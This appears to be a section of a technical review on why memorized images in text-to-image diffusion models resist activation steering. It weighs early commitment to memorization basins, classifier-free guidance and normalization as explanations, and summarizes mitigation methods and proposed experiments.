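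A simple test is to scale the steering vector to the length of each image's activation, as Wang and colleagues do. For version 1.4, scaling it to each group's standard deviation would be more precise. If memorized images then respond as much as generalized ones, the size of their activations caused the resistance. If they still resist, the later denoising steps are a more likely cause.

Measuring the vector's effect at the first steered step could separate the two explanations more directly. A researcher would run the denoiser on the same noisy image with and without the vector, then compare the two estimates. If normalization is responsible, the vector will already change the estimate less for memorized images than for other images. If later steps remove the edit, the first change will be about equal for both groups, and the difference between them will grow as sampling continues.

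## Early commitment and text guidance as rival explanations

Even without a spiky code, a memorized image could resist steering because sampling commits to the copy before the vector is added, or because the prompt keeps guiding sampling back to the copy.

### Memorization basins

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* gives early commitment a precise definition. Let F be one step of the sampler, which turns the current noisy image y into the next one. After each remaining step, an experimenter may add a push p of length at most δ:

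y′ = F(y) + p, with ‖p‖ ≤ δ.

A noisy image is in the memorization basin if every allowed sequence of pushes still ends in a memorized output.

No allowed sequence of pushes can take an image out of its basin. If one could, the image would reach a state from which some further allowed sequence leads to a picture other than the copy. Joining the two sequences would give an allowed route from the original state to that picture, which contradicts the definition of the basin. A larger δ allows more sequences, so the basin shrinks.

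The model with two training points, −1 and +1, shows how a sample enters a basin. Here +1 is the memorized image, the noise level halves at each step, and pushes can be up to 0.3. The most disruptive push is always −0.3, so working backwards from the end gives, for each noise level, the lowest value from which the sample is certain to finish at +1.

| Noise level | Sample without pushes | Edge of the basin |
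|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.72 |
| 2.5 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.625 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 0.3125 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The right pushes can still send this sample to −1 at a noise level of 1.25, but none can at 0.625. Larger pushes of 0.6 would work even later. At very low noise, three of them take a value of 1 to 0.4, then 0.1, then −0.05, and the denoiser then takes it to −1. Commitment therefore always depends on the size of the push.

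A picture can also change while it stays in a basin, because being in a basin means only that the output will still count as a copy. SSCD recognizes copies despite colour shifts, so a steering vector could redden a copied photograph without moving it out of the basin.

### When copied faces become fixed

*Spectral Signatures* examines when sampling commits, using a model trained without prompts on 4,096 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. Images this small made it possible to compute the full Jacobian of the network's noise prediction at many points along the 99 sampling steps. Its singular values are roughly proportional to 1 − k, where k is again the share of a change that the denoiser passes on. A large singular value therefore marks a direction in which the denoiser removes most of a change.

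At high noise, the singular values were about equal. At middle noise levels, one became much larger than the others, and the gap partly closed later. This also happened with new faces, but for copies the gap grew wider and then closed more completely. For each sample, the researchers marked the point where the gap grew fastest. After that point, adding a random noise vector a tenth as long as the noisy image changed the final picture much less if it was a copy.

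They then used optimization to search for pushes that would prevent a copy. These pushes averaged 0.003 per pixel at each step, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Across 5,000 memorized samples, the search prevented the copy in 96% of cases when the pushes began ten steps before the marker, 54% when they began at the marker, and 7% when they began ten steps after it. Larger pushes still worked at later steps, while random pushes of the same size almost never worked. Because the search can miss pushes that would work, the results show that escape becomes harder around the marker but don't prove that any sample was in a basin.

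Zhang and colleagues may have started steering too late. On noisy versions of the training faces, the lead was greatest at noise levels between about 0.7 and 2. Pixels between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the noise at those levels is at least 1.4 to 4 times as large as the variation in the picture, and probably more. Stable Diffusion's compressed images have a standard deviation of about 1, and steering began at a noise level of about 1.6. If Stable Diffusion commits at similar relative noise levels, Zhang and colleagues added the vectors during or after commitment. It may commit even earlier, because each of its images contains 16 times as many numbers, so hiding which image they came from takes more noise.

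Dodson and colleagues found related evidence in their CIFAR-10 model trained on 1,000 images. They added noise to images the model had never seen, denoised each one in a single step and checked whether the estimate was a copy of a training image. The share of copies peaked at about 26% for noise levels between 1.1 and 5.3, and fell to almost zero at very low noise. The late steps therefore seem to finish whatever image they are given. This supports early commitment, but it also suggests a vector strong enough to move an image well away from the copy might meet little resistance late in sampling.

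### How a prompt brings back its picture

At the first sampling step, the image is pure noise, so only the prompt can identify a particular training image. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim and colleagues show mathematically how a well-learned prompt can lead sampling from that noise to a copy of the training image.

The error in the estimated clean image is σ times the error in the predicted noise. If the squared noise error for a memorized pair averages e, the chance that the conditional pass comes within a distance r of the training image is at least

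1 − σ²e / r².

The formula holds for a noisy version of the training image, and approximately for pure noise when σ is large. Stable Diffusion starts at a noise level of about 13, so σ² is about 170. To be 90% sure of a typical error below 0.5 per number, the squared noise error has to average less than 0.00015 per number. Always predicting the average training image would give about 0.006, which is about 40 times that limit.

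The unconditional pass has no prompt, so its first estimate is close to the average training image, m. If the conditional pass returns the memorized image x*, the guided estimate is about

m + g(x* − m),

where g is the guidance scale. At g = 7.5, the sampler begins by moving towards a picture in which every difference between the memorized image and the average is 7.5 times too strong.

The result of that step is the input to both passes at the next one, so the unconditional pass now receives traces of the memorized image as well. By the end, both passes have to return it. The error in the final output is

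(conditional − x*) + (g − 1)(conditional − unconditional).

If the conditional pass is exactly right about a pixel and the unconditional pass is off by 0.1, the output is off by 0.65.

Kim and colleagues' measurements on Stable Diffusion v1.4 fit this account. At the first step, the conditional estimate was closer to the training image for the 135 prompts that produced copies than for the 311 other prompts. Its typical error then fell sharply over the next few steps for the copied prompts but rose for the others. The difference between the conditional and unconditional passes peaked early and then shrank, as expected if the unconditional pass catches up. The mathematics assumes ideal predictions, so these measurements don't prove that a trained model follows the account exactly.

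This process could make a copy hard to edit. If the prompt alone makes the conditional pass return the training image, changing the noisy image has little effect on the pass's estimate. Guidance then amplifies that estimate at every step, and the steering vector has to counteract it.

A model may need very little text guidance to reproduce a memorized image. In *Steering Away from Memorization*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion the memorized prompt "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast" and used text guidance for only the first two of 50 steps. The model still produced the memorized image. This is a single example, but a rough calculation shows why two steps could be enough.

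Suppose the conditional pass returns exactly the training image and the unconditional pass returns the average. Two steps lower the noise level from 13 to about 10.4. Because of guidance, the noisy image then contains about 1.5 times the difference between the training image and the average, whereas a real noisy version of the training image would contain it once. A person would still see only noise, but the difference is a pattern of 16,384 numbers, and along that pattern the noisy image is about 19 standard deviations from pure noise. The unconditional pass could easily detect the training image and complete it without the prompt, in which case text guidance would start the copying and early commitment would finish it.

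Karnik and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the risk of copying from the noisy image and the prompt. On unsteered samples, its AUROC for predicting a copy was 0.73 at step 1 and 0.86 at both step 5 and step 10. This suggests that the outcome is largely settled within the first few steps. But the evidence is limited because the network could also have learned which prompts are memorized.

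### Delaying guidance and changing the starting noise

If early guidance causes copying, leaving it out should help. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* proposed starting without guidance and tracking the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. For a memorized prompt, this difference stays large at first, then drops sharply. Waiting until after the drop to turn guidance on usually prevents the copy that earlier guidance would usually produce.

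An attraction basin in this sense is a region where guidance leads to the copy, but a sample can leave it by continuing without guidance. In a memorization basin, by contrast, no sequence of pushes up to size δ prevents the copy. The two ideas are compatible because removing guidance is probably a much larger change than the pushes in the face experiment.

When the drop happens depends on the starting noise. In *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Han, Kim and colleagues adjusted this noise so that the two passes differed less at the first step, and the drop came earlier. In one test, this let them turn guidance on at noise levels of about 6 to 8, rather than about 4 to 5. The results resembled the training images less than images made without the adjustment that matched their prompts equally well. In a second version, they adjusted each image's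 noise separately until the difference at the first step was small enough. They could then use guidance from the first step and still reduce copying.

A memorized prompt therefore doesn't always lead to a copy, even with the same weights and full guidance. But this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the adjustment both moves the starting point, which could avoid a basin, and weakens the prompt's initial effect.

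Delaying guidance reduces copying of training images but also makes the output match the prompt less closely. In tests by Karnik and colleagues, it lowered average SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.64 to 0.18 and the CLIP score for prompt match from 0.313 to 0.227. The average similarity between images made from the same starting noise with different prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.27, because the noise has already determined much of the picture by the time guidance starts.

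### Escaping a copy

The steering method in *Spectral Signatures*, called GeoSteer-DM, uses the dominant direction in the Jacobian to prevent copies. Let d be the part of a sampling step that comes from the model's prediction, and let v be the dominant direction, scaled to length 1. GeoSteer-DM replaces d with

d − 2(d·v)v,

which reverses the part along v and keeps everything else. If v is (1, 0), a step of (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), with the same length.

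The researchers tested this on 500 pairs of faces that started from the same noise. They used both a standard diffusion model and a rectified flow model, and compared GeoSteer-DM with random rotations of the same size.

| Model | Copies without steering | With random rotations | With GeoSteer-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 51.6% | 50.8% | 7.6% |
| Rectified flow | 60.2% | 58.6% | 8.0% |

The typical step turned by only 4°, which means the part along v was about 3.5% of its length. A change this small prevented most copies when it was in the right direction, while an equally large change in a random direction did almost nothing. There is no particular reason to expect an averaged style vector to point in the right direction.

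In the diffusion model, GeoSteer-DM acted only on the last 39 of 99 steps. Those steps began at a noise level of about 2, near the start of the range where the dominant direction was strongest, so this doesn't show that steering works after commitment.

GeoSteer-DM also replaces the copy instead of editing it, producing a different face, often with different features. An edit would keep the picture and change one attribute. GeoSteer-DM's success therefore shows that sampling can avoid a memorized image, but not that a vector can turn that image into a watercolour.

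Stable Diffusion is too large to compute a full Jacobian, so the researchers estimated the direction in which the difference between the two guidance passes changes most. They reversed the guidance along this direction in the first 18 of 50 steps and reduced guidance to 70% of its strength. The share of images with an SSCD score of at least 0.5 fell from 30.3% to 9.6%. In a smaller test, reducing guidance alone left the copy rate at 93.3%, and the reversal alone cut it to 60%. Those percentages could come from as few as 15 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

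Karnik and colleagues prevented copies with Reachability-Aware Diffusion Steering (RADS), which uses a small trained network to adjust the prompt's numerical encoding at every sampling step. The network learns to keep the image close to the prompt while avoiding a large difference between the two passes, which is a sign of copying. RADS lowered average similarity to the training image from 0.64 to 0.23 and reduced prompt match slightly, from 0.313 to 0.291. On 3,000 memorized prompts from another collection, similarity fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and prompt match from 0.301 to 0.254.

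Some of the images that avoided memorization also left out the prompt's subject. For "Mothers influence on her young hippo", RADS avoided the memorized picture but sometimes produced people instead of a hippo.

Karnik and colleagues came closer to measuring a threshold when they added random noise during the first ten steps. They used ten strongly memorized prompts and five starting noises, and varied the size of the added noise relative to what it was added to.

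| What they disturbed | Relative size | Similarity to training image | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.90 | 0.340 |
| Noisy image | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.340 |
| Noisy image | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.241 |
| Noisy image | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.173 |
| Prompt encoding | 1 | 0.63 | 0.333 |
| Prompt encoding | 2 | 0.47 | 0.322 |
| Prompt encoding | 4 | 0.31 | 0.287 |

Disturbances to the noisy image had almost no effect up to a size of 0.1. By 0.25, the output had largely lost both its resemblance to the memorized image and its match with the prompt. This looks like the threshold that Zhang and colleagues describe, but crossing it damaged the picture.

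Disturbing the prompt encoding reduced copying more gradually on average, though individual images may still have changed abruptly. When the disturbance had a relative size of 1, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.37. If 68% of the images had stayed at 0.90 and the rest had dropped to 0.05, the average would be 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.40, close to the measured values. The researchers did not repeat the test on ordinary prompts, so it can't show whether memorized images have a higher or sharper threshold than others.

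### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The early commitment explanation overlaps with one based on the low values of k that earlier measurements found near memorized images. If k is close to 0 in every direction, small pushes can't add up, so the sample behaves as if it were in a basin.

But steering that continues to the last step should still change the image, because no later step removes the final pushes. With k = 0 throughout, the edit was still 0.98 times the vector's effect on a single estimate. Early commitment is therefore a better explanation for why a copied composition survives than for why the style barely changes.

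Text guidance can lead a sample into a basin, but copying doesn't require it. The face model, which used no prompts, copied more than half the time at the end of training. Whether guidance makes steering harder in Stable Diffusion is a separate question.

Four experiments would help separate the causes. Each compares memorized and generalized images. The gap is the difference in how much the same vector changes their style. The last column covers the possibility that a spike in the activations makes a normalization layer shrink the vector.

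| Experiment | Early commitment | Text guidance | Spike shrinks the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer from the first step | Gap narrows | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Steer a memorizing model that takes no prompt | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
| Turn guidance off after a few steps, then steer | Gap remains | Gap narrows | Gap remains |
| Match the vector's size to the activation's size | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears |

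Steering from the first step requires vectors computed at high noise levels, because Zhang and colleagues' vectors may do little that early for any image. Generalized images must receive the same early steering, since a weaker effect on both memorized and generalized images would not be evidence about memorization. Early steering could also replace the memorized copy with a new picture, so a result counts as an edit only if it has the new style and still resembles the unsteered image.

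Suitable models without prompts already exist. The face model partway through training and Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model each produce both copies and new images, so researchers could compare the two within one network. The models' small images are poorly suited to steering artistic style, but researchers could steer brightness in both models, colour in the CIFAR-10 model, and smiles or glasses in the face model.

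Turning guidance off after the first few steps tests the role of text within Stable Diffusion. The test works only for prompts that still produce a copy of the memorized image after that, as in Karnik and colleagues' example. Once guidance is off, the sampler uses only the unconditional pass, so the steering vector must be added there. If memorized images become easier to edit than with guidance on, and generalized images do not, the prompt was helping to restore the copy.

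Scaling the vector to match the activation tests only for shrinkage by normalization, so it can't separate early commitment from text guidance. The causes may also add up, in which case each experiment would only partly reduce memorized images' resistance to steering. A model without prompts is a good place to start because it has no text guidance. Researchers could then vary the vector's size and the step at which steering starts together, and measure how much each contributes.
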